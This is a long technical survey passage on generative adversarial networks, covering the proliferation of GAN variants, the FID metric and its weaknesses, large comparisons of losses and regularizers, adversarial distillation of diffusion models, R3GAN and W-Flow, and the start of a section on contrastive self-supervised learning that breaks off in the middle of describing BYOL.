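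Training can also fail to settle, because gradient descent is designed to minimise one function and a GAN has two networks with opposed objectives. A standard toy example is the game x·y, in which one player changes x to lower the value and the other changes y to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps at the same time with learning rate η, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step. With η = 0.1, they are about 145 times as far away after 1,000 steps.

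In *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wiatrak, Albrecht and Nystrom (2019) point out that the remedies conflict, because a strong discriminator can detect mode collapse but a nearly perfect one gives the generator almost no gradient. They survey the many proposed fixes and conclude that none fully solved the problem.

### The GAN zoo

In April 2017 the GitHub user hindupuravinash started *The GAN Zoo* (2017), a public list of every named GAN, because new papers came out weekly and were hard to follow. *Adversarial Training in Affective Computing and Sentiment Analysis* (2018) estimated that there were more than 350 variants by that September, including CapsuleGAN, which is built on capsule networks. The blog post *GAN Roadmap* puts the list at over 500. The list was last updated in October 2023.

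Counts of papers vary much more. The web page *GANの歴史* ("History of GANs") quotes an estimate of about 11,800 GAN-related papers in 2018. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), whose later version covers papers up to June 2020, collected only about 460 in total. The larger figure probably includes papers that merely use or mention GANs. The survey's count rose every year from 2014 to 2019.

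Most of the influential variants changed one of three things. Some changed the loss:

| Variant | Discriminator minimises | Generator minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | −log D(x) − log(1 − D(G(z))) | −log D(G(z)) |
| LSGAN | (D(x) − 1)² + D(G(z))² | (D(G(z)) − 1)² |
| WGAN | D(G(z)) − D(x) | −D(G(z)) |
| WGAN-GP | WGAN loss + λ(‖∇D‖ − 1)² | −D(G(z)) |

LSGAN uses squared errors, which flatten out more slowly than the minimax loss. WGAN, the Wasserstein GAN, replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the fake distribution must move to become the real one. If all real data sit at 0 and all fakes at 10, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2. It stays at log 2 if the fakes move to 0.1, so the generator is not rewarded for the improvement, whereas the Wasserstein distance falls from 10 to 0.1.

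This works only if the discriminator's output never changes faster than its input. WGAN enforces the limit crudely, by clipping every weight to a small range. WGAN-GP instead adds a gradient penalty, which pushes the slope of D (‖∇D‖ in the table) towards 1 at points between real and fake images. λ sets the penalty's strength.

Other variants kept the loss and changed the regularization, the extra constraints placed on a network during training. Spectral normalization divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the most that matrix can stretch a vector. R1 regularization penalizes steep slopes of the discriminator at real images. Both keep the discriminator's output from jumping sharply between two flat regions, where the generator would have no slope to follow.

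The last group changed the architecture or its scale. DCGAN (2015) used convolutional layers and was the first GAN to produce recognisable images fairly reliably. BigGAN (2018) used far more weights and much larger batches. The StyleGAN series grew out of a method that starts with tiny images and adds layers during training. StyleGAN models do best on narrow subjects such as faces.

For *StudioGAN*, Kang, Shin and Park (2022) rebuilt 30 GANs in one software library. They report that spectral normalization produced good results on ImageNet, while WGAN and related methods did not. They divide modern GANs into two families: BigGAN and its relatives, which rely on spectral normalization, and the later StyleGANs, which rely on R1 regularization. So the regularizers and architectures lasted better than the new losses.

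### Fréchet Inception Distance

Identifying the best of 500 generators is hard because a GAN does not give the probability of an image and has no test accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues estimated probabilities indirectly, using a method they acknowledged works poorly for large images. Many later papers just showed sample images.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the score that became standard, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). To compute it, one passes many real and many generated images through Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records the numbers in one of its late layers. The mean μ and covariance Σ of these numbers summarise each set of images, and

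FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. With a single feature this reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation.

FID penalises lost variety. When it is computed on a single feature, and the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a generator with the right mean but half the standard deviation scores 0.25. This was an improvement on the older Inception Score, where a generator that made only one perfect image per class could get the top score. Heusel and colleagues also distorted real images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and FID rose steadily as the damage increased.

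It also shows what FID misses. A generator with the right spread but a mean of 0.5 also scores 0.25, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two faults. A generator that produces only −1 and +1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it gets a perfect score against a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation, even though its output doesn't resemble that curve.

Further problems come from how people use it:

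- A program that stored the training images and replayed them would get an excellent score.
- The score depends on details such as the number of images and whether the reference set is the training or the test data. These can change it by more than 10%.
- Kang and colleagues report, citing work by Parmar and colleagues, that common software libraries can shrink images in a way that leaves jagged artefacts, which affects the score. They also warn that a generator can gain if information from the Inception network leaks into its training.

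*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), a benchmark from Harvard, tested image models that, like GANs, need only one pass through a network. One of them, Improved MeanFlow, had an FID of 3.85 on ImageNet, but its pictures had visible distortions in faces and fine details. Two text-to-image systems, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1, made coherent pictures in 25 steps but had worse FIDs, 20.1 and 25.7. Improved MeanFlow scored lower on PickScore, which estimates human preference, with 20.1 compared with about 22 for each of the other two.

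The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two text-to-image systems, because Improved MeanFlow was trained on ImageNet and they were not. But the unfairness also reflects FID's weakness, which is that it measures resemblance to a particular set of photographs. PickScore is also a proxy, and the evidence of distortion is a selection of sample images, so the benchmark shows that FID can mislead but not how often.

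### Seven losses with equal tuning

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the new losses were better than the original ones. It compared the two 2014 losses with LSGAN, WGAN, WGAN-GP, DRAGAN and BEGAN. All of them used the same architecture, except that BEGAN required a different kind of discriminator of about the same size. For each loss and dataset, the researchers tried 100 random hyperparameter settings, then retrained the best one 50 times with new random seeds. Reproducing the experiments takes about 6.85 GPU-years.

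The table gives the average FID over the reruns. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
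| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the losses can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and found no evidence that any of them consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. WGAN-GP, for example, had the best score on CelebA and the worst on MNIST.

That conclusion is a little too strong for the table. WGAN had a lower average than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, by a trivial 0.1 on MNIST but by 13.7 on CelebA, where the standard deviations were 2.0 and 3.3. The tuning budget results support the conclusion better. With only a few settings per method, the researchers could not separate the methods statistically, and a "bad" method with a large budget beat a "good" one with a small budget. The settings that worked for the non-saturating GAN on one dataset also transferred to others better than WGAN's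 did. The averages also exclude some outlying runs, mostly severe mode collapses, which matter to anyone choosing a method.

A later study suggests that WGAN's lead depended on the training setup, not just the loss. In *Mind the (optimality) Gap*, Hazimeh and Ponomareva (2023) trained more than 25,000 GANs on the same four datasets, again with 100 random settings per method, but with a different architecture and longer training. This time the non-saturating GAN beat WGAN on CelebA, scoring 16.5 against WGAN's 23.4.

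They then added a rule that adjusts the discriminator's learning rate at every step. The rule raises the rate when the discriminator's loss is above its value in a perfect GAN (log 4, or about 1.39, for the non-saturating version) and lowers it when the loss is below that value.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, ordinary learning rate | CIFAR-10, adjusted rate | CelebA, ordinary learning rate | CelebA, adjusted rate |
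|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 42.1 | 41.1 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| LSGAN | 68.1 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 14.5 |
| WGAN | 49.9 | 41.8 | 23.4 | 17.1 |

With the two networks in better balance, the three losses came within a point of each other on CIFAR-10 and within three points on CelebA. Much of the earlier difference between losses therefore probably came from how easily the networks fall out of balance under each one. Hazimeh and Ponomareva were testing their own rule, but they tuned the versions without it just as heavily.

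O'Brien, Groh and Dubey (2018), in *Evaluating Generative Adversarial Networks on Explicitly Parameterized Distributions*, avoided FID by training 16 variants on artificial data whose true distribution they knew. On every dataset, the best variant depended on the measure. Their networks had only two layers each, so the result is weak evidence about image generation.

### Which regularizers helped

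Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, followed up with larger networks and images of up to 128×128 pixels, including about three million bedroom photographs. They varied the regularizer, the loss and the architecture one at a time, keeping the rest of the design fixed. They tested each method with 24 settings from the literature, running each setting with five seeds, and with up to 240 more settings from an automatic tuner.

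Spectral normalization was the most useful addition. It improved the images with every loss and both architectures, and it needed little tuning. In one comparison, it reached an FID below 100 after two hyperparameter settings, while the gradient penalty took at least six. The gradient penalty could also help, but it was hard to balance against the main loss and did not make training stable. Batch normalization in the discriminator made results worse. Combining regularizers gave further gains, but they were small for the compute used.

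Kurach and colleagues recommend the non-saturating loss from 2014 with spectral normalization for a new dataset and a limited budget. They also found differences between papers that were unrelated to the methods, such as different ways of cropping the "same" dataset, and they describe an "embarrassingly large gap" between good and bad implementations of one model.

Lucic and colleagues used small, simple images and only one architecture, and they acknowledge that bigger networks on harder data might show larger differences. Kurach and colleagues used harder data but only two architectures, and they left out BigGAN, StyleGAN and GANs that generate images of a requested class. Neither study tested the variants behind the most impressive pictures, so their results count against most of the new losses but not against every GAN variant.

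### How diffusion models overtook GANs

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, one takes a real image, mixes in a random amount of noise ε, and has a network predict the noise from the mixture x_t, where t says how noisy it is. The loss is the squared error

|ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε|²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 250 steps.

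In 2021 diffusion models still trailed GANs on ImageNet. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) at OpenAI suspected that this was partly because GAN architectures had been refined for years. They used ablations to improve the diffusion network step by step, and one change that helped was a building block taken from BigGAN. They also added classifier guidance, which uses the gradient of an image classifier to steer each denoising step towards the requested class. Guidance makes the images more convincing but less varied, a trade-off that GANs could already make.

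| ImageNet image size | BigGAN-deep FID | Diffusion FID | Diffusion FID with an added upsampling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128 | 6.02 | 2.97 | not reported |
| 256×256 | 6.95 | 4.59 | 3.94 |
| 512×512 | 8.43 | 7.72 | 3.85 |

Dhariwal and Nichol's comparison was more careful than most in the GAN literature. They recomputed the scores from public samples or models where they could, using the same code and reference images for every method. The diffusion models also covered more of the variety in the real data. The classifier used for guidance was trained on ImageNet, as was the network behind FID, so guidance might have raised the score more than the image quality. But the improved models also set records on tasks without class labels, where they used no classifier.

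In diffusion training, the model predicts the noise that was added, a target that does not depend on any other network. The resulting stable training loss mattered because a drop in it meant the model was getting better at its task, so a researcher could enlarge the network or train for longer and expect progress. In a GAN, the target moves whenever the discriminator changes, and the loss can be uninformative. Hazimeh and Ponomareva note that a GAN with every weight set to zero already has the ideal discriminator loss, although it generates nothing useful.

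The other reason is scale. Earlier work by Nichol and Dhariwal had found that diffusion models improve reliably with more compute, whereas GANs often collapsed unless researchers chose the hyperparameters and regularizers carefully. Many GAN variants were attempts to fix this instability, which diffusion models did not have.

GANs kept one clear advantage, their speed. A GAN makes an image in a single pass, while Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion models needed at least 25 passes to match BigGAN-deep. Speed is one reason adversarial training continued after 2021, both in R3GAN, a simplified GAN from 2024, and in adversarial distillation, which uses a discriminator to make diffusion models faster.

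## Adversarial training after diffusion models

Diffusion models replaced GANs as the standard way to make images, but discriminators are still in use. Developers train them against diffusion models to speed up generation, and against networks that compress images or produce speech.

### Why a one-step copy turns out blurry

According to Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, the original diffusion method took 1,000 steps and later samplers take tens, where each step is a full pass through a large network. Generating video takes the longest. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), the technical report on an open family of image and video models, says a five-second high-resolution clip takes 1,241 seconds to generate on one H100 GPU with 100 passes, and 235 seconds with 16.

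The simplest way to save steps is distillation with squared error, which trains a student network to produce in one step what its teacher, the diffusion model, produces in many. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *SeedVR2* that such students often give blurry results with fewer than eight steps.

The blur comes from the squared error. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in half of the plausible images and white (1) in the other half, and the student cannot tell which it should be. Answering 0 or 1 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while answering 0.5 gives 0.25. The student therefore learns to paint the pixel grey, though none of the plausible images has a grey pixel there. (A teacher that runs without randomness does give one definite image for each noise input. But nearby inputs can lead to very different images, and a single pass probably cannot follow such abrupt changes, so the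 student blends them.)

A discriminator penalises a grey pixel that only the student produces. Its ideal score for an image is the probability that the image is real, which is zero in this case. Black and white both pass, so the student can output either one.

### Adversarial distillation step by step

*Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) introduced the method behind SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stability AI's text-to-image model SDXL. It works as follows:

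1. The student starts as a copy of the diffusion model, so it can already draw.
2. The training program mixes noise into a real image, and the student removes all of it in one step.
3. A frozen image encoder processes the student's images and real ones. In SDXL-Turbo this is DINOv2, which learned to describe images without labels. Small trainable networks on top of it, called heads, score each image as real or fake.
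4. The heads learn to separate real from fake, and the student learns to raise its own scores.
5. A second loss adds fresh noise to the student's image, has the teacher remove it, and penalises the squared difference between the two images.

This arrangement avoids much of the trouble of ordinary GAN training, in which the generator at first produces obvious fakes and the discriminator has to learn what images look like from scratch. Here, both networks start with most of that knowledge.

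Later systems changed the details. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) builds its discriminator from the diffusion model's own encoder. Its developers argue that DINOv2 made training at high resolution impractical, which is probably why SDXL-Turbo stops at 512 pixels. They also warn that an adversarial loss alone does not force the student to cover everything the teacher can generate, a milder form of the old mode collapse problem. *NitroFusion* (2024) uses the teacher's images as the "real" ones and draws a random subset of heads from a large pool at each step. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) uses two discriminators, one for compressed images and one for pixels. *NitroFusion2* (November 2026) still used the basic recipe of a frozen diffusion model with light trainable heads.

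Many of these systems add the same amount of noise to real and generated images before the discriminator scores them. The noise makes the two sets overlap, which keeps the discriminator from separating them perfectly. If it could, the student would get no useful gradient.

The Kandinsky developers used adversarial distillation twice. Kandinsky Flash, from April 2024, cut the number of steps from 50 to 4. The video models of *Kandinsky 5.0* went from 100 passes to 16 in several stages. The earlier stages made the model faster but reduced visual quality, and the last stage used a discriminator to restore it. The discriminator's noise made training stable enough to drop the R1 penalty. In the developers' own human comparisons, quality held up at 16 passes.

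### Discriminators in image compressors and speech synthesis

Most large image generators run diffusion on a compressed version of the image. Stable Diffusion's compressor turns a 512×512 image with three colour values per pixel into a 64×64 grid with four numbers per cell, 48 times fewer numbers. The decoder has to fill in the fine texture that compression discarded, and training it on squared error alone would again make the output blurry. Its developers therefore added a loss that compares features from a pretrained network, and a discriminator that scores small patches of the image separately, because the lost detail is local texture. Every picture from Stable Diffusion passes through a decoder that was trained against a discriminator, even when the diffusion model itself was not.

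Wang and colleagues use a discriminator for a related purpose in SeedVR2, which restores damaged video in one step. Its generator and discriminator together have about 16 billion weights. The usual feature comparison would require decoding every video into pixels during training, which takes too much compute at high resolution, so they instead compare the discriminator's internal features for the restored and the true video.

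Speech synthesis has the same problem with averages. Many systems produce a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment, which a second network, the vocoder, turns into a sound wave. The spectrogram leaves out where each wave starts. A pure tone and the same tone shifted by half a cycle have the same spectrogram, but averaging them gives silence.

HiFi-GAN, a widely used vocoder from 2020, uses several discriminators and the least-squares loss from LSGAN. Some of the discriminators receive only every second, third, fifth, seventh or eleventh sample of the sound, which exposes errors in the repeating patterns of a voice. Others receive smoothed versions of the whole wave.

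### ROAD: a single adversarial loss

Most distillation methods use the discriminator only as a supplement. In *ROAD*, published in October, Li, You and Huang (2026) asked whether it was enough on its own. Their student starts as a copy of SDXL, then trains without further use of the teacher, using a single adversarial loss against 500,000 real captioned images.

The table compares one-step versions of SDXL with the original. Lower is better for FID, and higher is better for PickScore.

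| System | Training losses | FID | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, many steps | diffusion | 19.29 | 22.11 |
| Hyper-SDXL | trajectory, reward, score, adversarial | 33.66 | 22.71 |
| SDXL-Turbo | adversarial, score | 24.56 | 22.40 |
| DMD2 | score, adversarial | 19.01 | 22.09 |
| SiDA | score, adversarial | 15.23 | 21.72 |
| ROAD | adversarial | 11.03 | 22.13 |

ROAD has by far the best FID, but the system with the worst FID has the best PickScore. ROAD also has a better FID than its own teacher, while their PickScores are about equal, probably because ROAD trains towards real photographs and FID measures similarity to them. On a second model, SD3.5-M, ROAD reached an FID of 13.73 in one step, against 18.01 for the teacher in 40 steps, but its PickScore of 22.00 was below the teacher's 22.38. ROAD therefore shows that one adversarial loss is enough for a competitive one-step generator,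 but the FID gap overstates its lead.

The saving in compute is easier to interpret. Throughout training, DMD2 also trains a second network the size of the base model to track what the student currently produces. In Li and colleagues' own runs, ROAD matched the best FID of DMD2's released recipe with 1/9.25 of the GPU-hours.

ROAD takes four parts from the GAN literature:

- the non-saturating loss from the original 2014 paper
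- spectral normalization
- the R1 penalty, in an altered form
- projected features, a 2021 design in which the discriminator reads a frozen encoder through random mixtures of its outputs, so that it cannot rely on a few dominant features

The ablations show how much the parts matter. All the rows below use the same student and the same frozen encoder.

| Discriminator | FID |
|---|---|
| Convolutional heads, as in the 2021 design | 19.02 |
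| Transformer heads without slope limits | training collapsed |
| Transformer heads with spectral normalization and other slope limits | 14.54 |
| The same, with a new random mixture every 5,000 steps | 12.08 |
| The same, with the altered R1 penalty | 11.03 |

Li and colleagues noticed that with one fixed mixture the images improved quickly and then slowly got worse. When they swapped a new random mixture into trained discriminators, the gap between the average scores of real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0, so the discriminators had learned to separate them only through the original mixture. Redrawing the mixture every so often prevents this.

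ROAD changes R1 because R1 was designed for a discriminator with one output, while ROAD's discriminator gives a score for each position in the image. The usual shortcut averages the scores and penalises the slope of the average. If two scores have slopes of +3 and −3, the average has a slope of 0 and the penalty vanishes. ROAD instead penalises the average of the squared slopes, which here is (9 + 9)/2 = 9. Computing every slope separately would take too long, so ROAD estimates this average by giving each score a random sign, adding them up, squaring the slope of the sum and dividing by the number of scores. In this example, the squared slope is 0 when the signs are equal and 6² = 36 when they are opposite. The two cases are equally likely, so it averages 18, and dividing by the two scores gives 9.

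For each run in the ablations, Li and colleagues scored a checkpoint every 500 steps, up to 80 in a 40,000-step run, and reported the best FID. Choosing the best checkpoint lowers the reported FID by luck, especially in runs where the FID fluctuates more. The gap between 19.02 and 11.03 is too large for this to explain, but the last improvement, from 12.08 to 11.03, may be partly luck.

### R3GAN and the relativistic loss

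In a second line of work, researchers returned to training GANs from scratch. StyleGAN2, long the standard design for faces, had accumulated tricks that nobody fully understood. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) removed ten of these tricks, changed the loss, and then rebuilt the network with modern parts to create R3GAN. The table gives the FID on photographs of faces after short training runs.

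| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| With ten features removed | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With a ResNet-style network | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

The new loss lowered the FID by 0.8 points and the new network by 4.6. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss made the new network possible by keeping training stable while they changed the design. That is plausible, but the steps do not include the finished network with the old loss, so they do not separate the two effects. After full training, with hyperparameters tuned for the new design, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with StyleGAN2's published 3.78. On small ImageNet images it scored 2.09 in one pass, compared with 2.23 for a diffusion model that needs 79 passes. It covered slightly less of the variety in the data than diffusion models, and Huang and colleagues had not yet tested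 it on large ImageNet images or text prompts.

The new loss combines two gradient penalties with the relativistic loss. An ordinary discriminator scores each image alone. A relativistic one scores a real image x against a fake G(z), and the two networks minimise

discriminator: −log σ(C(x) − C(G(z)))

generator: −log σ(C(G(z)) − C(x))

where C is the raw score and σ turns a number into a probability. If the real image scores 8 and the fake 7, an ordinary discriminator is almost certain that the real one is real. The relativistic one gives it a probability of only σ(1) = 0.73, because the fake looks nearly as good. Huang and colleagues argue that this prevents mode collapse. With separate scores, the generator can push all its fakes just past one boundary and stop, while a paired comparison keeps a boundary near every real image.

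In a test on a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, training with only the R1 penalty, applied at real images, diverged under both the ordinary and the relativistic loss. Adding R2, the same penalty at fake images, made training stable under both. The generator then produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds with the ordinary loss and all of them with the relativistic loss.

The relativistic loss comes from one of the boom's many variant papers. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, tested several versions on CIFAR-10 and on pictures of cats, using a single random seed because of limited compute. Fixing the seed in advance ruled out picking the luckiest one, but the variation between runs is unknown. Without a gradient penalty, the version that R3GAN uses beat the standard GAN in only two of six CIFAR-10 set-ups. Its FID, where lower is better, was 51.0 against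 the standard GAN's 154.2 in one set-up and 55.3 against 41.3 in another. With a gradient penalty it reached 25.6, about level with spectral normalization's published 25.5. Jolicoeur-Martineau ends the paper by asking people with more computing power to run more experiments.

A careful reader in 2018 would have had good reason to dismiss this result as noise. The later evidence is better but still limited to one coverage test and a small gain on faces. Wang and colleagues have since adopted the loss for SeedVR2, along with an approximate R2 penalty, after finding that their earlier adversarial training deteriorated in long runs.

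### One step without a discriminator

If discriminators are useful mainly because they allow single-step generation, a simpler method that also works in one step would make them unnecessary. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, describe such a method, W-Flow. At each training step it produces a batch of images x, works out a direction V(x) in which each should move to make the batch more like a real one, and trains the generator f to output the moved images:

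minimise |f(z) − (x + ηV(x))|², with V(x) = T_real(x) − T_gen(x)

where η is the step size. T_real(x) is the average of the real examples matched to x, and T_gen(x) is the average of the generated examples matched to it. The first term pulls images towards real data, and the second keeps them from bunching together.

The matching has to use every real example equally. Suppose the real batch contains the numbers 0 and 10 and the generator has produced 8 and 9. If each moved to the nearest real number, both would go to 10 and nothing would cover 0. When both real numbers must be used, the matching with the smallest total squared distance sends 8 to 0 and 9 to 10, for a total of 65, against 85 for the other pairing. In a test on faces, where 95% of the real images showed older people and 5% children, W-Flow's output still included children, while Drifting Model, an earlier one-step method without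 a discriminator, lost almost all of them.

W-Flow scored an FID of 1.29 on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. The best GAN in the same comparison, StyleGAN-XL, scored 2.30, and a leading diffusion model scored 1.13 with 50 steps. These scores aren't comparable with ROAD's 11.03, which was measured on fewer images, generated from text prompts, and against different reference photographs.

W-Flow relies on the same pretrained tools as the adversarial methods. It compares images using the features of a frozen encoder and generates in Stable Diffusion's compressed space, so a decoder trained against a discriminator turns its output into pictures. So far it makes images of a requested ImageNet class, and Han and colleagues leave text prompts to future work. But for class-conditional images, the argument that fast generation needs an adversarial loss no longer holds.

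### How many variants it took

The systems above use different losses. ROAD uses the 2014 non-saturating loss, *Kandinsky 5.0* a hinge loss (which ignores images the discriminator already classifies correctly by a clear margin), HiFi-GAN the least-squares loss, and *NitroFusion* a loss of the same form as WGAN's. All of them work, which fits the 2017 finding that most losses reach similar scores with enough tuning.

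Apart from these interchangeable losses, about five ideas have lasted: limits on the slope of each layer, gradient penalties centred on zero, scoring by patch, pretrained features and, less certainly, the relativistic comparison. If these five had been scattered at random among the roughly 500 named GANs, researchers trying the GANs one by one would have had to test about 418 on average to find all five (5 × 501/6).

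But the order was not random, because some ideas grew out of others that have since fallen out of use. WGAN needed a discriminator whose output never changes too fast, and enforced this crudely by clipping weights. Spectral normalization was a better way to do the same thing, and it also helped GANs with other losses. WGAN-GP pushed the discriminator's slope towards 1. Huang and colleagues explain that this fails because the discriminator still has a slope when the generator is perfect, and so keeps pushing the generator away. R1 and R2 push the slope towards 0. Because later methods built on WGAN, it would be wrong to count it as one of the 495 failures.

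Better testing could have shortened the search, but only somewhat. The 2017 comparison of seven losses took 6.85 GPU-years, or about one per loss. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs could have tested all 500 variants in about six months, which would have cost little compared with the researchers' time. These tests would probably have picked out spectral normalization, as the 2019 study of regularizers did. They could easily have rejected the relativistic loss, which diverged in Huang and colleagues' test until they added a second penalty. Testing every pair of the 500 variants would have taken almost 125,000 GPU-years.

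## Contrastive self-supervised learning

DINOv2, the frozen encoder inside SDXL-Turbo's discriminator, came out of the boom in self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels on a task whose answers come from the data itself. Early tasks included colouring grey photographs and reordering the pieces of a cut-up image. Researchers used these tasks to learn a representation, the list of numbers into which the trained network turns an image, because other people can reuse it for tasks with few labels.

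From 2018 many groups moved to contrastive learning. They took an image, made two altered copies of it by cropping, recolouring or blurring, and trained the network to give these copies similar representations and copies of different images dissimilar ones. The alterations are called augmentations, the two copies are a positive pair, and copies of other images are negatives. (Losses of this type go back to 2006, and image retrieval used them long before the boom.)

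Almost every group reported linear evaluation, a test that freezes the trained network, trains one linear layer on top of it with ImageNet's labels, and measures accuracy on the 1,000 classes. A linear layer can do little by itself, so a high score means the network had already separated the classes.

### The InfoNCE loss on three images

The loss behind most of this work is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For image i in a batch it is

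L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij/τ) ]

where s_ij is the similarity between the first copy of image i and the second copy of image j. In most later methods it is the cosine of the angle between the two representations, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The temperature τ is a hyperparameter. This is the loss of an ordinary classifier that has to pick, out of all the second copies, the one that belongs to image i.

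Take a batch of a dog, a wolf and a car, with τ = 0.5 and made-up similarities:

| First copy | Similarity to second copy of dog, wolf, car | Exponentials | Share for the right match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9, 0.5, 0.0 | 6.05, 2.72, 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Wolf | 0.5, 0.6, 0.0 | 2.72, 3.32, 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Car | 0.0, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.00, 1.22, 4.95 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The average loss is 0.53. A network that gave every image the same representation would have a similarity of 1 for every pair, a share of one third for each match, and a loss of log 3, or 1.10. Researchers call this failure collapse, and the negatives prevent it by giving it a higher loss.

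The temperature sets how much the hardest negatives matter. In the wolf's row, the gradient pushes the wolf away from each negative in proportion to that negative's exponential. The dog accounts for 73% of the push at τ = 0.5 and more than 99% at τ = 0.1.

Van den Oord and colleagues also proved that log N minus the average loss, where N is the number of candidates, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two inputs (how much one reveals about the other). In the example, the bound is 1.10 − 0.53 = 0.57. It cannot exceed log N, which gave researchers a reason to want more negatives. The bound has probably not held up as an explanation of why the method works. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) cites later findings that enforcing strict bounds on mutual information can make the representations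 worse.

### From CPC to VICReg

Van den Oord and colleagues' contrastive predictive coding (CPC) cut each image into a 7×7 grid of overlapping patches and trained a network to recognise the representations of lower patches using those of the patches above. Linear evaluation gave 48.7% accuracy, against 39.6% for the best earlier single task in their comparison. With CPC trained on speech, a linear layer could tell 251 speakers apart with 97.4% accuracy, close to the 98.5% of a network trained with labels.

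The next problem was memory. InfoNCE improves with more negatives, and the obvious source is the rest of the batch, but an eight-GPU machine could hold at most 1,024 images at once. An earlier workaround stored a representation of every training image in a memory bank. Many of those were out of date, because the network had changed since it last processed the image. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, replaced the bank with a queue, which adds the newest batch and drops the oldest. To keep the queue consistent, a second encoder produces its entries and changes slowly:

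θ_k ← 0.999 θ_k + 0.001 θ_q

Gradient descent trains only the main encoder's weights, θ_q. At each step, the second encoder's weights, θ_k, move a thousandth of the way towards θ_q. This method, MoCo, scored 60.6%, against 58.0% for the memory bank. For seven tasks that involve finding or outlining objects, it also gave a better starting point than a network trained with ImageNet labels.

Batch normalisation mixes statistics across the images in a batch. In MoCo, this apparently leaked enough information for the network to find the matching copy of an image without learning useful features. Shuffling the images between GPUs fixed this by putting the two copies in different batches.

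*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which used very large batches instead of a queue. With the default batch of 4,096 images, each positive pair has 8,190 negatives, and training took up to 128 TPU cores. The reliance on large batches aged poorly, since MoCo's queue provides many negatives on ordinary hardware, but two of the paper's other findings lasted better.

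Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour alone. Augmentation that distorts the colours prevents this. Raising the distortion from an eighth of the default strength to full strength increased SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

The other was the projection head, a small network between the representation and the loss, which researchers discard after training. It improved accuracy by more than ten points. The loss rewards identical outputs for both copies, so the last layers lose information about whatever the augmentations change, and the layer before the head keeps more of it. When Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to detect how far an image had been rotated, its accuracy was 67.6% using the representation before the head and 25.6% using the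 output after it, compared with 25% for guessing.

SimCLR's experiments also show that accuracy on the matching task is only a proxy for the quality of the learned representations. At a temperature of 0.05, the network picked the right match 90.5% of the time and scored 59.7% in linear evaluation. At 0.1, its matching accuracy fell to 87.8%, but its linear evaluation score rose to 64.4%.

SimCLR reached 69.3% with a standard ResNet-50. A version four times as wide reached 76.5%, which Chen and colleagues describe as matching a ResNet-50 trained with labels. The comparison favors SimCLR, because the wide network has 375 million weights and the ordinary one has 24 million.

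Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, asked whether negatives were necessary. They started from an experiment in which the representation of a network with random weights scored 1.4%, while that of a second network, trained only to predict the first one's outputs, scored 18.8%. A network trained on a poor target can therefore outperform it and serve as the next target.

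Their method, BYOL, does this continuously. An online network processes one copy, and a small predictor on top of it tries to match the target network's output for the other copy, with the loss

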